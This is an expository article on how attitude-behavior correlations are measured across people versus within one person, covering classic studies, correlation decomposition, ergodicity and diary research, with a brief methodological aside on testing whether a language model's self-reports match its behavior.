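# Attitude-behavior correlations across people and consistency within a single language model

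## What does an attitude-behavior correlation measure?

In social psychology, an attitude is a person's standing favorable or unfavorable evaluation of something, such as a politician, a minority group, or giving blood. Researchers usually measure attitudes by asking people about them. Attitude-behavior consistency is the degree to which these self-reports match what people later do, and psychologists and sociologists have argued about it since the 1930s. More recently, researchers have asked the same question about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They test whether a model whose answers describe it as cautious or honest acts that way when a task gives it the chance. The results are hard to compare with the human figures because most of those figures describe differences among many people, and a study of one model has no such differences to measure.

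### From LaPiere to Kraus

*From Attitudes to Behaviour* (Armitage and Christian, 2003) describes a field that long assumed that attitudes predict behavior, often despite contrary evidence. The best-known such evidence came from the Stanford sociologist Richard LaPiere in 1934. He had toured the United States by car with a young Chinese couple at a time of strong anti-Chinese feeling. They stopped at about 250 hotels, restaurants and campgrounds, and only one turned them away. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to the same businesses to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no. Businesses he had never visited gave similar answers, so the visits probably did not cause the refusals.

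LaPiere compared the rate of refusals in person, below one percent, with the rate in writing, 92 percent. He did not compare businesses with one another to see whether those that sent harsher letters had also treated the guests less warmly. His two measures also differed in more than medium. The letter's question was about a whole group in the abstract, while the desk clerk faced two neatly dressed, smiling people accompanied by a professor, and the person who answered the letter may not have been the clerk. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that later writers have commonly misread the study for this reason. On their account, the study shows more about the limits of questionnaires than about hypocrisy, because the gap lay between a true attitude, meaning a tendency to act in a certain way, and whatever a questionnaire picks up.

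Other researchers measured attitudes and behavior in the same individuals to see whether they were correlated. In 1937 Corey compared scores on a highly reliable scale of attitudes toward cheating with an objective measure of behavior. The correlation was .02, so knowing someone's attitude didn't help predict whether they cheated. In 1969 Allan Wicker reviewed 42 studies of attitudes and behavior. Armitage and Christian report that the correlations averaged about .15 and rarely exceeded .30. Wicker concluded that attitudes and behavior were considerably more likely to be weakly related or unrelated than closely related. He also doubted that people have stable attitudes that influence both what they say and what they do. Frymier and Nadler write in their 2017 textbook chapter, *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors*, that the review caused "a real fracas among scholars."

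Later estimates are higher than Wicker's. Kraus's 1995 meta-analysis, *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, pooled 88 studies of attitudes and future behavior and found a mean correlation of .38, with higher values for some kinds of attitude and some ways of measuring. A larger meta-analysis, *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005), covered 797 studies and put the mean at .41 for behavior of average difficulty under average social pressure. Dai and Albarracín, in *It's time to do more research on the attitude–behavior relation*, cite a range of .24 to .54 from a 2019 review. Voting is an outlier, with a correlation that has reached .85. Wicker's average now looks too low as a general estimate, though the correlations vary too widely for any single figure to summarize the relation between attitudes and behavior.

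### What the coefficient means

A correlation coefficient, written r, is a number between −1 and 1. To compute one, a researcher needs a set of cases and two scores for each case. Here the cases are people, and the scores are an attitude x and a behavior y. For each person the researcher takes the distance of x from the group's average x and the distance of y from the group's average y, and multiplies the two distances. The product is positive when a person stands on the same side of both averages and negative when the person is high on one and low on the other. The coefficient is the sum of these products, divided by a term that removes the units:

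r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the two averages. r is 1 if all the points lie on a rising straight line and −1 if they all lie on a falling one. When r is near 0, there is almost no linear tendency for people with higher attitude scores to have higher behavior scores.

A correlation of .38 means that a straight-line prediction from attitudes accounts for about 14 percent of the variation in behavior among the people in the study, since .38 squared is .14. For Wicker's .15, the figure is about 2 percent. If both scores follow bell curves, then of every 100 people in the upper half on the attitude, about 62 are also in the upper half on the behavior when the correlation is .38, compared with about 55 at .15 and 50 with no correlation. A correlation of .38 is therefore useful for planning a health campaign, but a poor basis for predicting what any one person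 will do. *Attitudes and behavior*, Schuman and Johnson's 1976 review, reached a similar conclusion before the large meta-analyses existed. The review concluded that most studies found positive relations, large enough to suggest that important causes were at work but too small to make attitude answers "mechanical substitutes" for watching what people do.

A correlation between an attitude and a behavior does not establish that one causes the other. Frymier and Nadler give the example of malaria, which people once blamed on swamp air. People who breathed swamp air did contract the disease more often, but they got it from mosquitoes. An attitude and a behavior could likewise be correlated because a person's upbringing or friends shaped both.

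Every such coefficient also has a unit of analysis, the kind of case across which the researcher computes it and to which the conclusion applies. For Corey, and for the typical study in Kraus's pool, the unit is the person. The result is a between-person correlation, which measures how far people who score higher than others on the attitude also score higher than others on the behavior. The r of .38 from Kraus's 88 studies describes groups, not any individual in them, and could not have been computed if each group had contained only one person.

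### Keeping a promise and keeping one's rank

In everyday speech, a consistent person is one who does what he or she said. That is literal consistency: a match between what an individual said it would do and what it did, in the same units. A correlation captures something else, correlational consistency, which is agreement between the ordering of cases on the attitude and their ordering on the behavior, whatever the absolute levels. (Strictly, r also takes account of the spacing between cases.)

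Three invented groups of donors show how much the two can differ. Each group has five members, and each member pledges a sum to charity and later donates a sum.

| Donor | Half-givers: pledged | gave | Fifties: pledged | gave | Near misses: pledged | gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 48 | 51 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 49 | 48 |
| 3 | 60 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 80 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 51 | 52 |
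| 5 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 52 | 49 |
| **r** | **1** | | **none** | | **0** | |

None of the half-givers keeps the pledge, and the charity receives 150 instead of the 300 it expected, but the correlation between pledges and gifts is perfect. The average pledge is 60 and the average gift is 30, so the pledges differ from their average by −40, −20, 0, 20 and 40, and the gifts differ from theirs by exactly half as much. Multiplying each person's two differences and adding the products gives 2,000. The denominator is the square root of 4,000 × 1,000, which is also 2,000, so r = 1. Anyone who knows the pledges can rank the gifts without error. The correlation would also be 1 if everyone gave a tenth of the pledge, or the whole pledge plus 500.

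The fifties are completely reliable, but their correlation is undefined. Every pledge equals the average pledge and every gift equals the average gift, so all the distances from the average are zero and the formula gives zero divided by zero. This is different from a correlation of 0, because the fifties have no differences in pledges or gifts by which to rank them.

The near misses are in the table to show that the result for the fifties is more than an arithmetic oddity. They pledge slightly different sums, and each gives within 3 of the amount pledged. Their correlation is still 0, because the pledges differ so little that ordinary small deviations change the order. When people hardly differ in what they say or in what they do, a low correlation is weak evidence that they break their word.

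LaPiere's hotels come close to the case of the fifties, since all but one of them behaved alike. If the one place that turned the couple away was among the 118 that wrote "no," the correlation between reply and behavior across the 128 respondents would be about .03. If it was among the ten that gave some other reply, the correlation would be about −.30, and if it never replied, there would be no correlation to compute. The sign therefore depends on how one establishment replied. The hotel study is strong evidence of a gap in levels but almost no evidence about ordering, so it should not be compared with Wicker's .15 or Kraus's .38, although accounts of the field often group the three together.

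Researchers have continued to measure gaps in levels. During the civil rights movement, Linn asked white women whether they would pose with a black man for a photograph that would be widely distributed. The women later received what looked like a real request to do so. Kruglanski and colleagues report that 59 percent showed a discrepancy between the two answers, and that the discrepancy was greatest among women who had earlier expressed more positive attitudes. Linn compared each woman with herself, which LaPiere could not do with clerks and letters, so the 59 percent is a direct count of women who were literally inconsistent.

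Jerolmack and Khan (2014) discuss a more recent case in *Talk Is Cheap*. Pager and Quillian surveyed employers about a described applicant, a black man with a criminal record, and also recorded what happened when such men applied for jobs. The survey answers implied a callback rate of 61.7 percent, but the actual rate was 14.7 percent. Jerolmack and Khan conclude that the survey questions were useless for predicting what these employers did. The questions were plainly useless for predicting the overall callback rate, but we can't tell from these two percentages whether the employers who sounded more willing were also more likely to call. Even with a 47-point gap, ranking employers by stated willingness could give the same order as ranking them by likelihood of calling, as the half-givers show. To find out, we would need to compare each employer's survey answers with that employer's behavior.

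### When the subject is a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the response is complete. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use, so a given version of a model uses the same weights for every user.

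From one use of a model to the next, the main change is usually in the prompt, the text that the model receives. The prompt may include a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that a developer or company places before the user's messages and that the user usually can't see. Either the system prompt or the user's messages can contain a persona, a character description that the model is asked to adopt, such as a stern auditor or a shy teenager. Within a session, or single conversation, earlier turns remain in the prompt and affect later ones, but a new session starts without them unless the software carries notes across. Without such notes, a model in a new session has no earlier answers to stay consistent with, whereas the women in Linn's study could remember in the second interview what they had said in the first.

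A language model's answers vary by chance because it draws tokens at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much they vary. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives "yes" a probability of .8 and "no" a probability of .2, odds of four to one. At temperature 2 the odds shrink to two to one. At 0.5 they grow to sixteen to one, and close to 0 the answer is almost always "yes". Because of this variation, researchers usually ask the same question many times. Each sampled response or conversation is a run, and a fixed combination of wording, system prompt, persona, session history and sampling settings is a condition.

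Suppose a researcher wants to repeat the human work on one model. In one set of sessions, she asks the model whether it would admit an error in its own work, and it says yes in 90 of 100 runs. In another set, she gives it a task in which it has made an error, and it admits the error in 60 of 100 runs. The 30-point gap is the same kind of result as LaPiere's, and she needed only one model to measure it.

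She does not have a correlation like Kraus's, because her model is a single point on a chart of self-report against behavior, at 90 and 60, and a correlation needs at least two. She could try to get more points from the 200 runs by pairing the first answer with the first task, the second with the second, and so on. But only their place in her list connects them, and if she paired them in a different order she would get a different number. With the weights and both prompts fixed, those numbers would scatter around zero no matter how accurately the model's answers described its behavior.

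A researcher who tests a single model has only one case, so to obtain a correlation she must either add other models or vary something within this one, such as the wording, the persona or the session history. Kraus's .38 comes from comparing people with one another, whereas a .38 from varying one model would come from comparing that model's conditions. Nothing in how a correlation is calculated implies that the two figures will agree, even in sign.

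## Why can a correlation across people differ from the correlation within each person?

People who type fast usually make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly, because practice improves both speed and accuracy. But any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, take this example from the methodologist Ellen Hamaker. The correlation between speed and mistakes is negative across people and positive within each person, and both results are correct. A within-person correlation measures how closely one person's scores on two variables rise and fall together across occasions.

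*Ergodic Subspace Analysis* explains that such reversals can arise when two activities draw on the same resource. People with high incomes save and donate more than people with low incomes, so saving and donating are positively correlated across people. But when any one person donates more of their income, they have less left to save.

### Splitting one correlation into two parts

Suppose that, for three months, three donors each pledge a sum to charity at the start of the month and give a sum at the end.

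| Donor | Month 1: pledged / gave | Month 2: pledged / gave | Month 3: pledged / gave | Average: pledged / gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 / 30 | 20 / 20 | 30 / 10 | 20 / 20 |
| Ben | 40 / 40 | 50 / 30 | 30 / 50 | 40 / 40 |
| Cara | 70 / 50 | 50 / 70 | 60 / 60 | 60 / 60 |

Donors who pledge more on average also give more on average, and the correlation between the two averages is 1. Within each donor the correlation is −1, because each donor gives the least in the month they pledge the most. The correlation across all nine pairs of pledges and gifts, ignoring which donor made them, is .60.

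To see where the .60 comes from, take Cara's first month. Her pledge of 70 is 30 above the overall average of 40. Of that 30, 20 is there because Cara pledges more than other people, and 10 because she pledged more than she usually does. In general, for person i in month t:

x_it − x̄ = (x̄_i − x̄) + (x_it − x̄_i)

x̄_i is the person's own average and x̄ is the average of all the scores. The distance of Cara's gift of 50 from the average gift splits in the same way, into 20 for being Cara and −10 for that month. To calculate a correlation, we first multiply each score's distance by the matching gift's distance. Since each distance has two parts, this gives four products. The two that pair a personal average with a monthly deviation cancel when we add up a person's months, because anyone's deviations from their own average sum to zero. That leaves one product between people and one within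 people. Over the nine pairs, the products between people add up to 2,400 and the products within people to −600, for a total of 1,800.

The variation in each score splits too. The squared distances of the nine pledges from their average add up to 3,000, of which 2,400 comes from differences between the donors' averages. The variance share, written h², is the fraction of all variation that lies between people, here 2,400 / 3,000, or .80. The gifts have the same total and the same share. The correlation is the sum of the products, 1,800, divided by the square root of 3,000 × 3,000, which gives .60.

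For any set of scores, the sum of products between people equals r_between times the square root of the between-person variation in x times that in y. The same holds within people. Dividing both parts by the total variation gives the general formula:

r_total = h_x h_y r_between + √[(1 − h_x²)(1 − h_y²)] r_within

For the donors, this is .80 × 1 + .20 × (−1) = .60. The formula works just as well for models and prompts as for people and months.

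The sign of the total correlation can depend on how much of the variation lies between people. Suppose r_between is +.50 and r_within is −.50. If 80 percent of the variation in both scores lies between people, r_total = .80 × .50 − .20 × .50 = +.30. If only 20 percent does, r_total = .20 × .50 − .80 × .50 = −.30. At 50 percent, r_total is zero. Three researchers could therefore report a positive relation, a negative relation and no relation, even though the correlations between and within people were the same in all three studies.

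A researcher who measures each person once, as in an ordinary survey, can't separate a person's usual level from that day's deviation. If the survey has many respondents and takes place on a typical day, its correlation across people estimates r_total. That correlation is close to r_between, the correlation of people's averages, only when each person's scores hardly change from day to day.

r_between and r_within do not constrain each other. If we add 40 to each of Ann's gifts and subtract 40 from each of Cara's, r_between falls from 1 to −1, while the correlation within each donor stays at −1. If we instead keep the donors' original averages but have all three give exactly what they pledge each month, r_within rises from −1 to 1, while r_between stays at 1. *What ergodicity means for you* demonstrates the same independence with simulations and analytic results. We also cannot work out r_between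 and r_within from r_total. With variance shares of one half, an r_total of .30 could come from an r_between of .60 and an r_within of 0, from 0 and .60, or from 1 and −.40.

### The ecological fallacy

Sociologists encountered this problem in data on places before psychologists studied it in people. In the 1930s and 1940s, they often had figures for districts or states but not for the residents, and they used correlations across places to learn about individual behavior. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), Robinson worked out how correlations across places relate to correlations across individuals. His equation rearranges the one above, with areas in place of donors and residents in place of months.

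Robinson used the 1930 US census for people aged 10 and over. Across the Census Bureau's nine divisions, which are groups of states, the correlation between the percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents was .946. Across individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was .203. Divisions with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy, with a correlation of −.619, but foreign-born individuals were more likely to be illiterate than native-born ones, about 10 percent against 3 percent, which gives a correlation of +.118. The signs differed because immigrants had mostly settled in parts of the country where other people were more likely to be literate.

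The choice of areas also mattered. Using 48 states instead of nine divisions changed the .946 to .773 and the −.619 to −.526, although the residents were the same. Robinson concluded that correlations across areas cannot substitute for correlations across individuals. Using them that way is now called the ecological fallacy, and Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, traces the idea to a 1939 paper by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike.

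Robinson recommended correlating the properties of individuals instead. That works for a sociologist who wants to know which people are illiterate, but a psychologist who wants to know what a person will do when her attitude changes still has the same problem. A correlation across people can differ from the correlation across occasions within one person, just as a correlation across states can differ from the correlation across residents within one state.

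### Variables that rank people

Inferring from many people to one can also go wrong when psychologists explain behavior. They often use a latent variable, such as intelligence or an attitude, which they can't observe directly and infer from patterns in people's answers. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued that a variable that accounts for differences among people need not operate inside each of them.

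Their example is the sentence "If Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower on the test." It sounds like a statement about Einstein's mind, but the usual evidence for it comes from testing many people once. Such data contain only one level of intelligence for Einstein, so they can't show that his answers vary with his intelligence, and without that covariation there is no evidence that one causes the other. The data do support the claim that a less intelligent person in Einstein's place would have scored lower. For height, we know that a change within one person has the same effect as a difference between two people, because platform shoes would let Einstein reach the same shelf as a taller man. For intelligence or attitudes, someone would have to show this.

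A model can fit data across people well without describing each person. Borsboom and colleagues cite simulations by Peter Molenaar and others in which each simulated person had a different structure, some with one latent variable and some with two or more. A model with only one or two latent variables still fitted the data across people very well. Percentages of explained variance can be misread in a similar way. Squaring Kraus's correlation gives 14 percent, which is a share of the differences among people, not of what each person does.

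Borsboom and colleagues distinguished three possibilities. A construct is locally homogeneous if people vary over time along the same dimension on which they differ from one another. They suggested that this may be true of mood, arousal "and perhaps some attitudes". A construct is locally heterogeneous if its structure differs from person to person. Attitude researchers were then debating whether positive and negative feelings are two ends of one scale or two separate systems, and Borsboom and colleagues pointed out that the answer might be one scale for some people and two for others. A construct is locally irrelevant if it hardly changes within anyone. Its variance share is then close to 1, and there is almost no variation within a person for it to explain. They found it embarrassing that psychologists could not say which class attitudes, intelligence or personality traits belong to.

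Weinberger objected in 2015 that a variable can't be a cause in a population without being a cause for at least one of its members. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replied that a position on a latent variable is only a position relative to other people, so it can change while the person stays the same. For example, Vincenzo Nibali, who won the 2014 Tour de France, would have lost the yellow jersey if he had ridden more slowly or if someone else had ridden faster. This reply keeps the argument consistent, but Borsboom admits that if a latent variable is only a matter of rank, it makes little sense to study the effect of a drug on depression. A campaign to change people's attitudes so that they act differently would make little sense either, since its organizers want to change each person and not the person's rank.

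### Ergodicity

Molenaar's *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004) took up the question of when results across people do carry over to one person. (Idiographic research studies the individual case.) His answer used ergodicity, a concept from statistical physics. A process is ergodic if statistics computed across individuals at one time equal those computed within one individual over time. Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, gives two conditions for normally distributed processes:

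- **Homogeneity across individuals:** every person follows exactly the same dynamic model. Nobody has a different average, a different amount of variation or a different link between one variable and another.
- **Stationarity over time:** each person's average stays constant, without trends or cycles, and the dependence of one score on an earlier one is a matter only of how far apart they are in time.

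These are demanding conditions. *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* points out that if smoking were ergodic and 20 percent of a population smoked, everyone would be a smoker for 20 percent of their lives. Learning violates stationarity because a learner's average changes. Homogeneity can fail even when everyone reacts in the same way. In *Ergodicity in psychology*, Hamaker and Schuurman (2025) imagine a diary study in which a drink lowers each participant's anxiety by the same amount, but the people who drink more are also more anxious on average. A survey of these participants on a single evening would find that drinking and anxiety are positively correlated.

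In the decomposition, homogeneity means that people do not differ in their long-run averages. The between-person shares of variance are then zero, so the first term of the formula is zero and r_total equals r_within. Attitude researchers usually assume instead that people have standing evaluations and that these differ from person to person. If they are right, attitudes are not homogeneous and therefore not ergodic.

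Molenaar writes that without ergodicity there is "no lawful relation" between the structure of differences among people and the structure of changes within a person. If this means that we can't deduce one from the other, the example of the three donors supports it. But the two structures don't have to differ, and we need data to find out how often they do.

### Comparing the two levels in real data

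Fisher and colleagues reanalyzed six studies in which people repeatedly reported their feelings or had their heartbeat recorded. In the first, 78 people, some with anxiety or depression and some healthy, answered questions on their phones four times a day for 30 days. The second recorded heart rate and a measure of how breathing affects it in 69 people, most of them with post-traumatic stress or panic disorder. The third collected daily reports from people with personality disorders, and the analysis included 83 of them. In the fourth and fifth, which had about 60 people each, participants made reports ten times a day for six days before treatment in a clinical trial. The sixth used data from 535 people in a Dutch diary project.

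The researchers arranged each data set as a grid, with a column for each person and a row for each occasion. A correlation down a column describes one person over time, while a correlation along a row describes everyone on one occasion, as an ordinary survey would. Both use the same answers, so different questions or participants could not explain a difference between them. The table shows the average correlation of each kind, with its standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread, in parentheses.

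| Sample and pair of variables | Within individuals (SD) | Across individuals (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 1: depressed mood and loss of pleasure | .47 (.23) | .75 (.07) |
| 1: depressed mood and worry | .40 (.22) | .71 (.08) |
| 1: fear and avoidance | .23 (.23) | .46 (.11) |
| 2: heart rate and breathing effect | −.35 (.22) | −.39 (.08) |
| 3: positive and negative feelings | .05 (.23) | .01 (.09) |
| 4: positive and negative feelings | −.33 (.28) | −.26 (.07) |
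| 5: positive and negative feelings | −.58 (.21) | −.50 (.09) |
| 6: the same, low arousal | −.46 (.21) | −.66 (.07) |
| 6: the same, high arousal | −.39 (.22) | −.43 (.08) |

Fisher and colleagues count four of the nine pairs as agreeing on average, all of them between positive and negative feelings. For the heart measures, the gap grew from .04 to .21 once the researchers removed the dependence of each reading on earlier ones. In the first sample, the correlations across people were much higher than those within each person. The two averages did not have opposite signs in any pair, unlike in the example of the typists.

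Correlations within individuals had 2.09 to 4 times the spread of correlations across people. The correlation between depressed mood and worry was .71 across people, but individuals' own correlations ranged from −.11 to .89. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* highlights fear and avoidance, which were uncorrelated in some participants and negatively correlated in a few, who were apparently more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid of it.

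The ratios of two to four depend partly on sample size. All the rows in a sample contain the same people, so the correlations along them differ mostly by chance, and they would differ less with more people in each row. A bigger study could therefore produce a bigger ratio even if the individuals were no more diverse. The spread among individuals is better evidence that they differ. If everyone in the first sample had had the same true correlation of .47 between depressed mood and loss of pleasure, chance would have spread the estimates, each from about 130 reports, by only about .07. The actual spread was .23, and still .22 after the correction for earlier reports, so these people really did differ. The wide spread for positive and negative feelings also fits Borsboom's suspicion that the two are opposites for some people and nearly independent for others, though a correlation alone doesn't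 establish how a person's feelings are structured.

None of the six studies related an attitude to a behavior. The closest pair was fear and avoidance, both of which participants self-reported. Most of the samples also came from clinical research. The results are good evidence that a correlation across people can be a poor guide to an individual, but we can't infer from them how large the discrepancy is for attitudes.

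### Is ergodicity necessary?

Fisher and colleagues also argued that results across people generalize to an individual only if the process is ergodic. Adolf and Fried disputed this requirement in a 2019 letter, *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*. Ergodicity guarantees that results carry over, but they may carry over without it.

Suppose that half the variation in each score lies between people, and that the correlation is .40 for people's averages and also .40 within every person. The decomposition then gives r_total = .50 × .40 + .50 × .40 = .40. The process isn't ergodic, because people have different averages, but a single survey would still give the right correlation for each person.

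Adolf and Fried see ergodicity as a matter of degree. Results across people and within a person may match once a researcher controls for how people differ or change. Adolf and Fried call this conditional equivalence. In the imagined drinking study, subtracting each person's averages is enough, since the effect of a drink is then the same for everyone. Random assignment can also account for differences between people, even if nobody knows what they are. If a researcher randomly assigns people to a drug or a placebo, stable differences between them won't systematically favor either group. The result then estimates the drug's effect within the average person, provided that effects are stable over time.

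However, the average person may not resemble many real people. *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions* documents claims in experimental psychology that rested on group results and described only a minority of the participants. Random assignment also doesn't help with most attitude-behavior correlations, because the researchers measured attitudes that people already had. They would have to identify the relevant differences and control for them directly, and Adolf and Fried's short letter has no data on how often this works. Their logical point is still valid, and so is Fisher's finding that the individuals in these samples differed too much for one correlation to describe them all.

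Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, suggest linking differences between people to changes within a person indirectly, through a theory that explains both. Scientists learned that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing smokers with nonsmokers, although nothing about smoking is ergodic. This worked because a theory of what smoke does to a body has consequences for both, and evidence of either kind can count against it. The theory that attitudes guide behavior likewise predicts that people with different attitudes will act differently, and that a person whose attitude changes will begin to act differently. Wicker and Kraus collected evidence on the first prediction. To test the second, researchers have to follow the same people over time or change their attitudes in an experiment.

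## What have human studies found when they compared attitudes and behavior within one person?

Some psychologists have studied individuals by comparing one person's views of several options or behaviors. For example, a researcher can compare a woman's attitudes toward the pill and condoms when she is choosing a contraceptive, without waiting for either attitude to change. Other psychologists question the same person repeatedly over days or weeks.

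### Comparing a person's options

Davidson and Morrison (1983), in *Predicting contraceptive behavior from attitudes*, studied 349 married couples and tried two ways of predicting which of four contraceptive methods they would use. The across-subjects procedure compares different people's attitudes toward one method, so people who favor the pill more than others do should use it. The within-subjects procedure compares one person's attitudes toward the different methods, so each person should use the method he or she favors most. Suppose a woman rates the pill 6 out of 7 and the diaphragm 7, and the average rating of the pill is 4. Comparing her with other women suggests that she will use the pill, but comparing her own ratings suggests that she will use the diaphragm.

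*Toward person-centred measures of contraceptive demand* (Boydell, Wright and colleagues, 2025) lists the study's correlations between predicted and actual contraceptive use over one year for 221 married women.

| Method | Across subjects | Within subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Condom | .63 | .86 |
| Pill | .77 | .83 |
| IUD | .85 | .94 |
| Diaphragm | .78 | .92 |

The within-subjects procedure did better for all four methods, and the gain was largest for condoms. One likely reason is that the methods are substitutes. A couple happy with the diaphragm has little use for the pill, however much they approve of it. Another likely reason is response bias, here a tendency to rate everything high or low. This bias distorts comparisons between women but mostly cancels out when a researcher compares one woman's own ratings.

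The figures in the right-hand column are correlations across women; only the predictions came from comparisons within a person. Each figure is a phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables, in this case whether the procedure predicted that a woman would use condoms and whether she did. All eight figures are far above Kraus's average of .38, perhaps partly because many of these women were already using the method they preferred.

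Researchers need more than four options to compute a correlation within one person. *Using normative beliefs in the context of the theory of reasoned action* explains the usual method, which is to ask each participant about many behaviors, such as everything a person might do to prevent cancer. The researcher can then correlate attitudes with intentions across people for one behavior, or across behaviors for one person.

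Trafimow and Finlay used analyses both across and within people in *The importance of subjective norms for a minority of people* (1996). They examined whether people's intentions depend more on their own attitudes or on subjective norms, meaning what they think the important people in their lives want them to do. Earlier analyses across people had found an effect of norms. The analyses within people showed that some participants mainly followed their attitudes and others mainly followed norms. When Trafimow and Finlay left out the norm-followers, the effect of norms across the remaining people disappeared and the effect of attitudes grew, so what had seemed to be a modest influence on everyone came from a minority.

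They measured intentions as the outcome. Hagger, Hardcastle and colleagues (2014), in *Autonomous and controlled motivational regulations for multiple health-related behaviors*, used the same method but also measured behavior. They asked 140 students in Britain and Australia about their intentions for 20 behaviors, including exercising, avoiding caffeine and brushing their teeth. Four weeks later, the students reported how often they had done each one. When computed across students for each behavior, the correlation between intention and behavior averaged .40. When computed across the 20 behaviors for each student, the median correlation was .66.

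The higher figure is weaker evidence of personal consistency than it looks. Most students probably intend to brush their teeth every day and do so, while fewer intend to avoid caffeine and fewer manage it. Because students share these habits, a classmate's intentions would also predict a student's behavior fairly well. The shared habits raise the correlation across behaviors but don't distinguish one student from another. For toothbrushing and seat belts, intentions did not significantly predict which students did more, just as we could not use pledges to rank the donors who all pledged and gave 50. The .66 was computed from raw scores, and to isolate what is particular to each student, we would first have to subtract each behavior's average across students.

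### Following a person through time

Diary studies avoid this problem by sticking to one behavior. They only work if people's attitudes change over time, and Borsboom and colleagues complained in 2003 that nobody knew whether they did. At least some attitudes do change. In *From Daily Attitudes to Alcohol‐Related Harm* (2026), 70 percent of the variation in daily attitudes toward heavy drinking was within people, and participants intended to drink more on days when their attitude was more favorable than usual. *Beyond the cross-section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of exercise in which about 50 and 71 percent of the variation in intentions was within people. Some of this variation is error, since a single daily question is an imprecise measure, but error alone would not predict what people do next.

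Most diary studies measure intentions rather than attitudes. In the theory of planned behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen proposed in 1985, attitudes affect behavior through intentions, so these studies test the last step, from intention to behavior.

In *Mind the Gap?*, Inauen, Shrout and colleagues (2016) studied snacking among young adults in Germany. For a week, 45 participants received a text message every three hours from 11 a.m. to 11 p.m. Each time, they rated on a nine-point scale how strongly they intended, at that moment, to avoid unhealthy snacks, and listed what they had eaten since the last message. The researchers split each rating into the person's average and the deviation from it, as with the donors' pledges, and used both to predict snacking over the next three hours, across 1,068 observations.

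Participants ate 53 percent fewer unhealthy snacks when their intention was one unit above their own usual level (95 percent confidence interval, 27 to 70 percent). One unit is a large difference because Inauen and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, so it covers the full range from "not at all" to "very strongly". A rise of one point on the original scale corresponds to about 9 percent fewer snacks.

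The study could not establish whether participants with stronger average intentions ate more or fewer snacks than other participants. The estimate was 36 percent more snacks per unit of intention, but the confidence interval ran from 36 percent fewer to nearly three times as many. The study had little chance of settling the direction, because only 6 percent of the variation in snacking was between people and everyone had said beforehand that they generally intended to avoid unhealthy snacks. There is stronger evidence that this relation differs from the within-person one, since a direct test found the difference statistically significant (p = .023).

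Inauen and colleagues didn't manipulate anyone's intentions, so something else may have changed both the intention and the snacking. For example, someone on the way to a birthday party might give up on avoiding cake and then find a lot of it there. Answering so many questions does not seem to have changed people's habits, because a comparison group of 44 people who kept no diary reported similar snacking and intentions before and after the week.

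Exercise studies suggest that the relation between intention and activity within a person depends on the person and the circumstances. In *The dynamic nature of physical activity intentions* (2011), 30 young adults rated their intentions every week for ten weeks and wore pedometers for the first four. On weekdays, the effect of a week of stronger intentions on activity depended on how strong the person's intentions usually were. The study found no such pattern on weekends. *From intention to behavior*, a study of daily step counts, found a weaker link between intention and steps on days when participants faced worse obstacles than usual.

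Samuelson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-regulatory moderators of the intention–behavior gap in physical activity*, had much more data, with 20,491 observations from 228 young Americans over up to a year. Participants answered phone prompts at random moments about whether they were going to walk or exercise in the next hour, and a smartwatch recorded their movement. Movement was about 50 percent higher in the hour after a "yes" than after a "no". The researchers fitted 14 statistical models, each with a different trait or state that might affect the relation between intention and movement. A person's "yes" on a particular occasion significantly predicted movement in 13 of the models, while the share of a person's answers that were "yes" did so in only six. All 14 models used the same data, so these aren't independent tests. The researchers also left out nearly half of the answers because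 the participant was undecided, had not thought about it, or was already exercising. The relation was stronger for some participants than for others, and the models fitted much better when they allowed for this.

Literal consistency is separate from correlation within a person too. In the diary study *Positive associations between day-level physical activity and healthy eating* (2026), people taking a health course fell short of their exercise intentions on 59 percent of days and their eating intentions on 66 percent. The average shortfall was about 10 points for each. As with the half-givers, a regular shortfall need not lower the correlation between intentions and behavior.

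### Is the relation within a person usually stronger?

The wider evidence is more mixed than the snacking study, which might suggest that intentions predict changes in one person's behavior even when they can't predict differences between people. *Associations Between Social Cognitive Determinants and Movement-Related Behaviors* (Bittel, 2023) reviewed 24 articles based on repeated measurements in daily life, with 1,891 participants. Six of the articles related a day's intention to physical activity, and four of those consistently found that people were more active when they intended to be. The methods differed too much for Bittel to pool the results, so the review has no average to compare with Kraus's .38.

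In one of the two exceptions, McDonald and colleagues followed seven older adults for two to seven months around the time they retired, and analyzed each person separately. According to Bittel's review, one person was more likely to exercise when their intentions were stronger, another was less likely to, and the other five showed no clear relation. Seven people are too few to show how common each pattern is, but a large diary study could find a positive average even if some of its participants were like these.

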